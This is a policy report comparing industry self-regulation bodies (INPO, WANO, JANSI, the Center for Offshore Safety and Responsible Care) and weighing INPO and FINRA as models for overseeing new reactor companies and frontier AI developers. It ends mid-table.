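Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, belonged to WANO, which had a regional centre in Tokyo. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant's emergency power supplies, and three reactors melted down. WANO keeps its reviews confidential, so the public cannot tell whether its reviewers had ever warned Tokyo Electric about flooding. Either they missed the most important danger at the plant, or the company ignored their warning and WANO could not make it act.

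WANO's peer reviewers could easily have missed Fukushima Daiichi's vulnerability to a tsunami because they looked mainly at how people operated plants. Surviving the tsunami depended on the height of the sea defences and the position of the backup power, which were matters of design. A well-trained crew with excellent procedures could have impressed reviewers even at a plant that was badly exposed to the sea. INPO's evaluators had a similar difficulty at Davis-Besse.

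After Fukushima, WANO moved closer to INPO's model. The executive interviewed by Nuclear Engineering International described a stronger focus on accountability and said that chief executives now receive a number ranking their performance after a peer review. The number makes the review harder to misunderstand, but WANO still has no way to attach a financial penalty to a bad one.

### The Japan Nuclear Safety Institute

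Japan's government regulator had also failed. *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (Katsuta and Suzuki, 2020) calls this failure one of the main causes of the accident. In 2012 Japan created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which rewrote the country's safety standards. That November, the nuclear industry launched the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI). The utilities' federation said it had modelled JANSI on INPO and WANO, according to *Japan's Nuclear Companies Establish INPO-Style Nuclear Safety Institute* (ENEWSPF, 2012).

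Japanese companies had copied parts of INPO before Fukushima. In 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokai accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction. World Nuclear News' *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation* (2012) reports that the industry responded by forming the Nuclear Safety Network, which ran peer reviews, promoted safety culture and spread information. A later body, the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, analysed operating experience and worked with INPO and WANO.

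By 2011 Japan had peer reviews, a system for sharing lessons and regular contact with INPO, but these did not protect Fukushima Daiichi. The Japanese industry admitted to "insufficient efforts in the past" when it launched JANSI. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* says JANSI was to have greater authority than the Technology Institute.

According to slides from the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (2013), JANSI's authority was meant to come from its independence and from "peer pressure" among chief executives. Only its chairman can approve its technical evaluations and recommendations, and the companies that run the plants are to have no influence over them. The chief executives of all these companies meet about four times a year, when the chairman advises them directly and they commit to improvements in front of one another.

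On paper, the chairman's sole control over evaluations is a stronger protection than INPO has, since INPO's president answers to a board of mostly utility chief executives. But the slides only describe a plan, and whether a chairman would stand up to a powerful company won't be clear without a case like Peach Bottom. There is also little public evidence about how JANSI rates plants or how a poor rating affects a company.

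JANSI's effect on safety is even harder to measure than INPO's. Most Japanese reactors stood idle for years after Fukushima, so scram rates and capacity factors are poor evidence of whether their owners were improving. JANSI also began work in the same year as the new regulator, whose approval was required to restart reactors, so the companies would have had a strong reason to improve even without JANSI.

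### Why the oil spill commission wanted an INPO

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, about 50 miles off Louisiana, killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from the Macondo well beneath it for almost three months. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. The cement had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests.

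The Oil Spill Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, thought the problem extended beyond these companies. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission took this as a sign that regulation and company culture mattered more than any danger inherent in the work.

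It turned to INPO because oil and nuclear companies face a similar kind of risk. Both use complicated technology that rarely causes a disaster, so people can become complacent. In both industries, companies also suffer for each other's accidents. The spill led to a moratorium that stopped deepwater drilling by companies with no connection to BP's well. The oil industry could also easily afford an inspection body, since INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million and BP's spill cost tens of billions.

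The commission also expected that government inspectors would always know less than the industry, partly because oil companies pay better. INPO avoids this problem partly by matching industry salaries. Because the oil and gas under federal waters belong to the public, the government could also require companies that drilled there to join a safety institute. American utilities joined INPO without any such requirement.

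But the commission wanted an institute only as an addition to government regulation. It cited two failures of self-regulation. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It abandoned the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. Electric utilities had also avoided regulation of the toxic ash from coal plants by adopting a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

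That dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, one of INPO's earliest members, so joining a strong safety body for one hazard had not made the company careful about another. A remark by Michael Morris, the head of American Electric Power, in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* suggests a possible reason. He said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about some of its coal units.

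The commission overstated INPO's power when it wrote that INPO's concerns about Peach Bottom had prompted the NRC to shut the plant. The NRC acted on reports from General Electric's engineers after INPO's warnings had failed. This strengthens the commission's case for a strong regulator.

### How oil companies differ from nuclear utilities

American nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, while oil companies keep moving into new areas with new equipment. Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of ExxonMobil, told the commission that his industry could learn from INPO's principles for sharing good practice and judging competence, but he seemed to doubt that it could adopt the whole model.

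Responsibility is also more divided offshore. A nuclear utility runs its own plant, but oil companies all rely on contractors to help drill their wells. At Macondo, people from BP, Transocean and Halliburton made decisions without fully understanding the risks the others were taking. An institute that inspected only the company in charge of a well would miss much of the work, so the commission wanted members to hold their contractors to the same standards.

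Oil companies compete and keep some of their technology secret, a problem the utilities that founded INPO had seldom faced. Michael Bromwich, the head of the government's offshore regulator, warned that oil companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see confidential designs. Tillerson told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", but that principle is harder to apply to a lesson about a new drilling method that gives one company an advantage than to a lesson about testing cement. Companies would also need assurance that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

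The offshore oil industry ranges from large global companies to small independent producers, and a company that could never pay for a disaster has less to lose from one than BP did. The law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages from a spill at $75 million in most cases, on top of the cost of removing the oil. After BP's spill, Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion or abolishing it, but small producers feared that they could not afford the insurance, and the effort stalled.

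An institute was still possible despite these obstacles. The commission pointed out that nuclear utilities had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, when each behaved like an "island unto itself". There were too many offshore operations to cover at once, but the commission thought inspectors could start with the riskiest wells. It also thought companies could report their audit scores to their boards and insurers.

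The commission was much firmer in its conclusion that the new institute had to operate apart from the American Petroleum Institute (API). API wrote most of the industry's safety standards, and the government had turned many of them into regulations. But API was also the industry's main lobbyist and regularly opposed rules that would raise its members' costs. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", the same danger Peter Bradford had warned INPO's founders about in 1980.

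### The Center for Offshore Safety

API created the Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011 as one of its own units. That January, it had responded to the commission's report by saying it was already developing a deepwater safety programme based on the best practices of the nuclear and chemical industries. According to National Geographic, it also complained that the report "casts doubt on an entire industry based on its study of a single incident". The complaint resembled the commission's own reason for proposing an institute, that one company's accident damages every company's reputation.

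API closely controls the Center, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023). API approves the Center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews the material the Center produces for companies and the public. By March 2021 the Center had 18 members, including 11 of about 60 companies operating wells in federal waters and three of 17 drilling contractors. API members that operate offshore must join, but other companies can stay out.

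The Center's main influence comes from audits. Since 2010 the government has required every offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system, a plan for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The government first proposed this requirement in 1991, but API asked it to wait while API wrote its own standard. API published the standard in 1993 as voluntary guidance and opposed later attempts to make such systems compulsory. After the spill, the government based the 2010 rule on API's standard.

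The first audits under the rule used such different methods that the regulator could not tell how well many of the systems worked. The Center wrote common instructions and began accrediting audit firms. In 2013 the regulator required operators to use independent auditors and gave the Center a formal role in the process. The Center's director said in *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (Oil & Gas Journal) that essentially every audit had used the Center's tools and methods.

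Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that API came out of the crisis with more influence than before. The commission had recommended almost the opposite, but API had written the standard on which the rule was based, and one of its units now accredited the people who checked compliance.

*Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), a report by an expert committee of the National Academies, assesses the Center more favourably. It notes that the Center belongs to API's technical side, which is organised separately from its lobbying, and that using an existing organisation saved money that could go to safety. The Center also cut its membership fee to a nominal amount, which attracted smaller companies. Its members account for about 60 per cent of production in federal waters, so counting companies understates its coverage.

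Even so, the Center copied only part of INPO. Its members share safety data and good practices, but outside audit firms do most of the checking, and a company can operate offshore without joining. An earlier National Academies committee had recommended requiring companies to join before working offshore. In 2012 another committee preferred using each company's own trained auditors, provided they were independent of the facility, because it thought companies would take their findings more seriously. The regulator chose outside firms, probably because the public would trust them more. INPO's visiting peers have some of each advantage.

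The results offshore are mixed. Ten years after the spill, the third round of audits showed progress, but some companies were still much less committed than others. Workers rarely send reports directly to the industry's confidential incident system, while the aviation system it was based on receives about 100,000 a year. The National Academies point out that people in aviation have legal protection when they report their own mistakes, and offshore workers don't.

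Former members of the presidential commission gave the industry a B-minus for its reforms and Congress a D-plus, according to Efstathiou's *Panel Report Card*. They thought drilling had become safer, and the National Academies reached the same conclusion in 2023. But Safety+Health's *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon* reports that the National Academies found "little evidence" of companies working together to improve safety culture, which was the main thing the commission had hoped to copy from INPO. The Center deserves only part of the credit for safer drilling, because the government also created a dedicated safety regulator and tightened its rules on preventing blowouts.

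### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that people who did not live near a plant made little distinction between chemical companies.

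The association required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Members had to work on reducing waste, for example, but each could decide how much to reduce it, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that did not comply, but it never did so in the 1990s.

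King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They had much better data than anyone has for INPO, because American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government and many chemical companies had not joined the programme. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

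Simply adding up pounds of emissions would treat arsenic like rubbing alcohol. King and Lenox therefore divided the amount of each of 246 chemicals by the size of accidental spill that companies must report, which is smaller for more toxic substances. If a plant released 10 pounds of a chemical with a one-pound limit and 20,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit, its weighted emissions would be:

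10 ÷ 1 + 20,000 ÷ 5,000 = 14

They then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally release that year. As a simplified example, suppose the normal figure fell from 9 to 8 the next year, while this plant's emissions fell from 14 to 12. The plant went from 5 above normal to 4 above, so its relative improvement was 1, even though its emissions fell by 2. Comparing plants to the normal figure prevents a company from getting credit for progress the whole industry was making.

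Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as one would expect if they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than similar companies. After allowing for such differences, King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and in their main analysis members improved more slowly.

That slower improvement is less certain than the lack of a benefit. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test could have missed a real difference. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

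The chemical industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but Responsible Care members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while non-members improved faster than before. Without the non-members for comparison, the programme would have looked like a success, and no such comparison is available for INPO.

King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for the good name and then made little effort. They also point out that a shared reputation differs from a shared physical resource such as a fishery. Fishermen can solve overfishing only by catching fewer fish, but a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion, whether or not the companies pollute less. The oil spill commission had cited Responsible Care as a case in which peer pressure worked with little use of formal sanctions, but King and Lenox's results give that view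 little support.

King and Lenox think INPO may have done better because it had fewer members, less competition among them and the backing of the NRC. They propose that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can find out how a company is performing and punish it if necessary.

The programme may have done better on accidents, which are closer to INPO's work, than on emissions. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the statistical method. Over the same period, membership was associated with about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution. Companies may have made more effort to prevent accidents because accidents are expensive for them, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

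### What outside checks added

The industry later addressed several of these criticisms. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the vice president in charge of the programme said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members' security measures now needed outside verification. From 2005, members also had to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

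King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry had responded constructively after some initial resistance, and that the changes seemed to be helping. Members had become more likely to use management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also reported that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern, but prices could rise for that reason even if the plants became no safer.

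Later studies were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory, and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar method on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. If membership was already preventing accidents, there may have been fewer left for certification to prevent.

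An auditor who certifies a management system can confirm that a company has a plan and follows it, but the plan may still be too modest. INPO's evaluators can criticise results as well as procedures. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), published by the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, says that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so it doesn't show whether the programme caused the reduction.

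### The cases side by side

These organisations differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. INPO is the only one known to have had both a strong regulator behind it and an insurer that requires membership.

| Case | Shared fate | Sanctions | Independence from lobbying | Insurer | Government backstop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Strong | Peer pressure, private ratings, suspension | Separate from the industry's policy body | Requires membership and sees evaluations | NRC can shut plants | Probably improved training and operation; missed Davis-Besse |
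| WANO | Strong, but spread across many countries | Mainly peer pressure; numerical ratings came late | Separate body | No common insurer | Varies by country | Nearly all operators joined; did not prevent Fukushima |
| JANSI | Strong after Fukushima | Chief executives commit to improvements before their peers | Chairman controls evaluations | Unclear | New independent regulator since 2012 | Too little public evidence to judge |
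| Center for Offshore Safety | Real, but weaker for small firms | Few of its own | Part of API | No known link | Regulator requires outside audits | Better audits; uneven commitment to safety |
| Responsible Care | Mainly shared reputation | Expulsion possible but unused in the 1990s | Run by the trade association | No known link | Pollution laws, but no regulator enforcing the codes | No faster fall in emissions; possibly fewer accidents |

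## New reactor companies and the limits of voluntary membership

No law requires an American company to belong to INPO. For more than four decades this hardly mattered, because every organisation with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant was a member. Now dozens of young companies, several with money from technology investors, plan to build reactors much smaller than today's. Most have never built a reactor. Some want to own and run their reactors instead of selling them to utilities, and many have not decided whether to work with INPO.

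### Who has joined so far

A company can take part in INPO as a full member or as a supplier. According to INPO's *New Nuclear*, members agree to apply its standards and to help other members do the same. INPO also rates their plants. Companies that design or supply reactors can join the Supplier Participant Program, which offers help starting up new plants, loans of staff and a place in industry discussions. INPO does not mention ratings for suppliers, so a start-up in this programme can get a lot of advice without much pressure to follow it.

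In April 2026 Camacho contacted all nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for new reactors. Only Natura Resources was in INPO's supplier programme. Oklo hoped to join it as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programmes. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying what they would do, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

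INPO had done better with the rest of the industry. Its supplier programme included 11 reactor vendors, both established manufacturers such as Westinghouse and newer companies such as TerraPower and X-energy. It had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies and begun talking to another five. INPO's Jeff Place said that these companies were most of the front-runners. He had told Gallier in January that many of the companies INPO had barely spoken to were developing microreactors, the smallest designs.

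On 21 July TerraPower, which Bill Gates helped to found, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a full member. TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026) says it joined as an "operating member" to support Kemmerer Unit 1, a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming cooled by liquid sodium. The company received its construction permit from the NRC in March, started building in April and expects to finish in 2030. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) says it plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. INPO will therefore have several years to influence how TerraPower trains its staff and organises their work before the reactor starts.

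TerraPower was not in the pilot programme, so its joining INPO did not change the April count of one member among the nine pilot companies. But TerraPower joined about four months after it got its permit, and others may also wait until they have a plant to build. This suggests that the April count overstated the problem, because most of the nine companies were still years from selling electricity.

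A reactor project by Dow, the chemical company, will be the next test of INPO's claim that every permit holder is a member. Patel (2026), in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*, reports that the NRC issued a construction permit for the project on 9 November. X-energy, which designed the gas-cooled reactor, already takes part in INPO as a supplier, but the claim will stay true only if the company responsible for the plant becomes a member.

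### Reactors without an NRC licence

The pilot programme lets companies start a test reactor with authorisation from the Department of Energy, before they need an NRC licence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to aim to have at least three reactors reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary.

Four reactors met the 4 July deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). Antares was first, in early June, and Valar followed soon afterwards. Deployable Energy's reactor became critical on 1 July and Aalo's at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July. NRIC's *Industry Accomplishment* notes that Deployable belonged to a separate government scheme, so only three of the nine pilot companies met the deadline. By early November, five new designs had become critical, according to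 POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

The government met its goal, but criticality is an early step. The Department of Energy (2026) describes Aalo's test as a "zero-power" demonstration, in which the reactor sustained a chain reaction but produced almost no heat. Aalo plans to generate electricity with a second reactor in 2027. Radiant missed the deadline. ANS's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC* lists five phases in Radiant's test plan. Zero-power criticality is the second, and the last is a 150-hour run without any action by an operator.

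None of the four companies that met the deadline was on INPO's list of suppliers in April. A zero-power test poses little danger to the public because the fuel produces little of the decay heat that melted the core at Three Mile Island. The risk will grow as the companies move to full power, which some could do while still under the department's authority. INPO is partly responsible for this gap. Place told Gallier that INPO had not decided what support to offer reactors that the department authorises, although it expected to talk to their owners once they went commercial.

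### Why the start-ups hesitate

Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to the company, told Camacho that applying INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions that needed careful thought. He also said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because Aalo did not yet understand how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. In the meantime, he said, Aalo would use good practices from INPO and elsewhere.

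The point about size is reasonable. Aalo's planned reactor would generate 10 megawatts of electricity. If it turned a third of its heat into electricity, it would produce about 30 megawatts of heat, and its decay heat just after shutdown would be:

30 × 6% = 1.8 megawatts

A small reactor can be much easier to cool than one the size of Three Mile Island's, and contains less radioactive material that could escape. INPO's methods depend heavily on watching people work. POWER reports that rules the NRC has proposed for microreactors could let one operator oversee a whole fleet remotely, which would leave a team of 20 evaluators with few people to observe at each site.

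Cost is another obstacle. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that these companies would question anything that did not contribute directly to their profits. INPO does not publish what it would charge a microreactor, but its budget gives a rough idea of the problem. Shared equally among the country's 95 reactors, it comes to:

$110 million ÷ 95 ≈ $1.2 million a year

At an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, a 10-megawatt reactor running for 8,000 hours would earn:

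10 × 8,000 × $80 = $6.4 million a year

An equal share would take nearly a fifth of that income, compared with about 0.2 per cent for a 1,000-megawatt plant. INPO could charge small reactors much less, and it made an exception for very small plants in 1980. But the work of evaluating a plant does not shrink in proportion to its output, so somebody would still have to pay for that work.

Glotfelty was also right that nobody knew how the NRC would oversee these reactors. *Oversight and Inspection Strategies for Microreactors During Operational Phase* (Aird, 2025) reports that NRC staff expected to inspect microreactors about as often as research reactors and thought permanent resident inspectors were unlikely, though this is not yet the agency's official position. In September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* covered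 eight sets of proposed changes that had been open for comment that summer. Still, a company can let experienced operators review its training plans before the rules are final.

Start-ups also have trade secrets to protect. INPO's founders rarely competed for customers, but today's reactor developers compete for both investors and buyers, and a design may be most of what a company owns. INPO uses nondisclosure agreements to protect such information. Devanney, a critic of INPO, also argues that the big utilities control it and are "not inclined to welcome new competition". INPO's efforts to recruit newcomers are evidence against this, as are some utilities' plans to buy small reactors. But a start-up that wants to sell power directly to a data centre could still be uneasy about a board made up mostly of its rivals' chief executives.

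### INPO's reply

INPO's main argument is still shared fate, which Place extends to accidents at newcomers' plants. An accident at a small reactor may still harm other companies, because the public could react strongly even if little radiation escaped, as it did after Three Mile Island. There would also be many more reactors, since matching one large plant takes a hundred 10-megawatt ones. Each would need to be a hundred times less likely to have an accident to keep the total number of accidents the same.

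Place also argues that better operation lowers costs. He puts the cost of recovering from a simple scram at $10 million, but that figure cannot apply to a 10-megawatt reactor, which would earn $6.4 million a year on the assumptions above. A day without output would cost it about $19,000 in sales, compared with $1.9 million for a large plant. A small company could still suffer badly from an unreliable reactor if its customer cancelled the contract or its investors lost confidence, but INPO will need examples that fit small companies.

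INPO has more to offer on people and ordinary equipment. Place pointed out that staff at any plant can make mistakes, and that the pumps and turbines outside a new kind of reactor are often similar to those in existing plants. INPO's staff also visit a gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay in China several times a year, and they helped its owners move from construction to operation. In the United States, INPO is adjusting its training accreditation for newcomers and has invited them to join an advisory committee on new plants, where they can say what support they need and try to change how INPO works.

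INPO should limit how far it goes to attract new reactor companies. If it made membership easy for companies that did little to improve, they could use its name to reassure investors and neighbours, as some chemical companies may have done with Responsible Care. The supplier programme already carries some of this risk, because outsiders may not realise how much less it requires than membership does.

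### Why 1979 was different

The utilities set up INPO with Three Mile Island fresh in their minds, but the people starting reactor companies today have no comparable memory. The Fukushima accident in 2011 set back plans for new American reactors, but most of the start-ups did not exist yet. Aalo achieved a chain reaction less than three years after it was founded.

The utilities also had a great deal to lose if their reactors had to shut, whereas a start-up without a working plant has no reactor income to lose. A start-up is arguably more vulnerable to an accident elsewhere, because a large utility would survive one and a start-up might never raise money again. But a young company is more likely to fail by running out of money before it finishes its reactor. Spending time on INPO may seem to increase that risk, while the benefit is a small reduction in the chance of an accident years later.

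Their investors may encourage the same choice. A utility in 1979 could hope to recover INPO's fees from its customers, but a start-up has to pay them with its investors' money. Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference* (2025) describes the pilot programme as a way to speed up testing and unlock private funding, so a company that reaches a milestone sooner may raise its next round more easily. Investors can also lose no more than they put in, even if an accident costs other people far more.

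Newcomers can also benefit from INPO without joining. Existing plants already train operators, share lessons and maintain the industry's good reputation, and a start-up can hire people from those plants. INPO's founders could not rely on others to do this work, because nobody was doing it.

### What could still bring them in

Insurance was one of the strongest pressures on the utilities, but it affects small reactors unevenly. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sells cover for damage that an accident causes outside a plant. Seth Breitmaier, who leads its specialty risk engineering, said in WTW's *The Atomic Effect* (2026) that ANI does not insure reactors under the authority of the Energy Department or the military, because the government provides other financial protection for them. Insurers therefore have little influence over a pilot company until it seeks an NRC licence. ANI then follows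 the NRC's checks first and looks at INPO's work "when available", so a good record with INPO is useful but not compulsory.

Property insurance could matter more, because NEIL requires the utilities it insures to belong to INPO. McArdle (2020), in *NEIL Perspectives*, notes that the NRC's requirement of up to $1.06 billion in cover was the same for a reactor of any size. Even a tiny reactor's owner would therefore seem to have a strong reason to join, unless the owner found another insurer or the NRC lowered the amount, which is far out of proportion to a 10-megawatt plant. The law also exempts reactors under 100 megawatts from sharing the cost of another company's accident, so their owners lack one of the financial ties that connect the owners of large plants.

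Customers could require INPO membership in their contracts. Meta has an agreement with TerraPower for up to eight plants by 2035, and it has good reason to want them run well because its data centres would depend on their power. Buyers of very small reactors could also require membership, since a start-up with a single buyer would find it hard to refuse that buyer's conditions. Radiant has agreed to supply a microreactor to a Space Force base in Colorado. Place expects the military to look for outside companies to operate such reactors, and if it chose existing utilities, INPO's members would run them. So far there is little public evidence that buyers demand membership.

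Banks have similar reasons to ask companies to work with INPO, because they get their money back only if a plant runs steadily for many years. Pressure from banks should affect a company building a large plant with borrowed money more than one testing a prototype with investors' money. The government is also a major funder. *US cost-sharing thrusts next-gen nuclear into construction phase* (Shenk, 2026) reports that federal support helped TerraPower and Kairos Power start building in April. The support comes from a $3.2 billion programme launched in 2020. The Energy Department could make work with INPO a condition of such support, and it could do the same for test reactors, over which insurers and banks have little influence.

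The NRC can push newcomers towards INPO more directly through its training rule. Place told Gallier that any newcomer using either of the two established licensing routes (Part 50 and Part 52) must meet the rule, and INPO's accreditation is the usual way to do so. TerraPower is using Part 50. A microreactor company may be able to choose Part 57 instead, a route the NRC proposed in April 2026. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects Part 57 to cut licensing to six to 12 months and to allow joint applications and approvals for whole fleets. Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* describes another proposed shortcut, for designs that the Energy Department or the military has already authorised. If these routes have weaker training requirements, they will weaken the main legal reason for companies to deal with INPO.

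Under a more promising idea in Aird's paper, NRC staff would let microreactor owners choose whether to report performance indicators, but would inspect them more often if they refused. The NRC could treat INPO membership similarly, as long as it still did enough of its own inspections to notice when INPO had missed something. Aird also suggests inspecting the control centre of a remotely operated fleet and only a sample of its sites, which would make INPO's evaluations much cheaper too.

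Existing utilities could pay part of the remaining cost. They have far more to lose from a newcomer's accident than the newcomer does, so they may benefit from offering start-ups cheap or free evaluations for the first few years. If they covered the full $1.2 million share for each of ten small reactors, each of the 22 members would pay about $550,000 a year, less than a third of the cost of a single day's lost output at one of their large plants.

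## INPO as a model for AI companies

Reactor start-ups can join INPO, which has inspected nuclear plants since 1980, but the companies that train the most capable AI models have no equivalent. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj argues that these companies should regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. Bhardwaj calls them hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness can push the others to follow, and argues that they need to act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

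*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) makes a more detailed case and uses INPO directly. Trout thinks a serious AI accident would damage every developer's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged the utilities'. It could even bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in which the public would also lose the technology's benefits. Trout would therefore require the large developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, ideally from an insurer they owned together, as the utilities own NEIL. They would also police each other through that insurer. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in this conclusion, although the company did not fund the article.

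Other researchers draw on the nuclear industry more loosely. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, take lessons from voluntary safety efforts in aviation and nuclear power. They conclude that such efforts can make good use of AI companies' expertise, but two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology have also drawn a lot of criticism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, many of them about weapons and arms races. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and develops unpredictably, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, because we can learn from finding out why a policy would fail for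 AI. It makes sense to use INPO this way, by asking which of the conditions that helped it would also hold for an AI body.

### From FINRA to the White House accord

Most people designing an industry body for AI have started from a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (April 2026) proposed a similar body for AI in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

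The idea spread quickly. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. In July Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with federal supervision. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

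*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes how the Google plan would work. Companies would submit new models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

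A draft executive order on federal supervision failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 adds, in a fuller Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that the heads of Meta and the chip maker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

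The three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and work out how companies should carry out promises they have already made. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or who could join. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

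On 29 September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a separate, voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions unanswered.

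The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for the controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

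None of these dated commitments requires a company to show its results to the other five, so its rivals might not learn of serious faults that an auditor finds. The accord therefore lacks the shared ratings that create much of INPO's peer pressure. It is more like the audits that followed the Deepwater Horizon spill than like INPO.

### How FINRA's design differs from INPO's

| | INPO | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
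|---|---|---|---|
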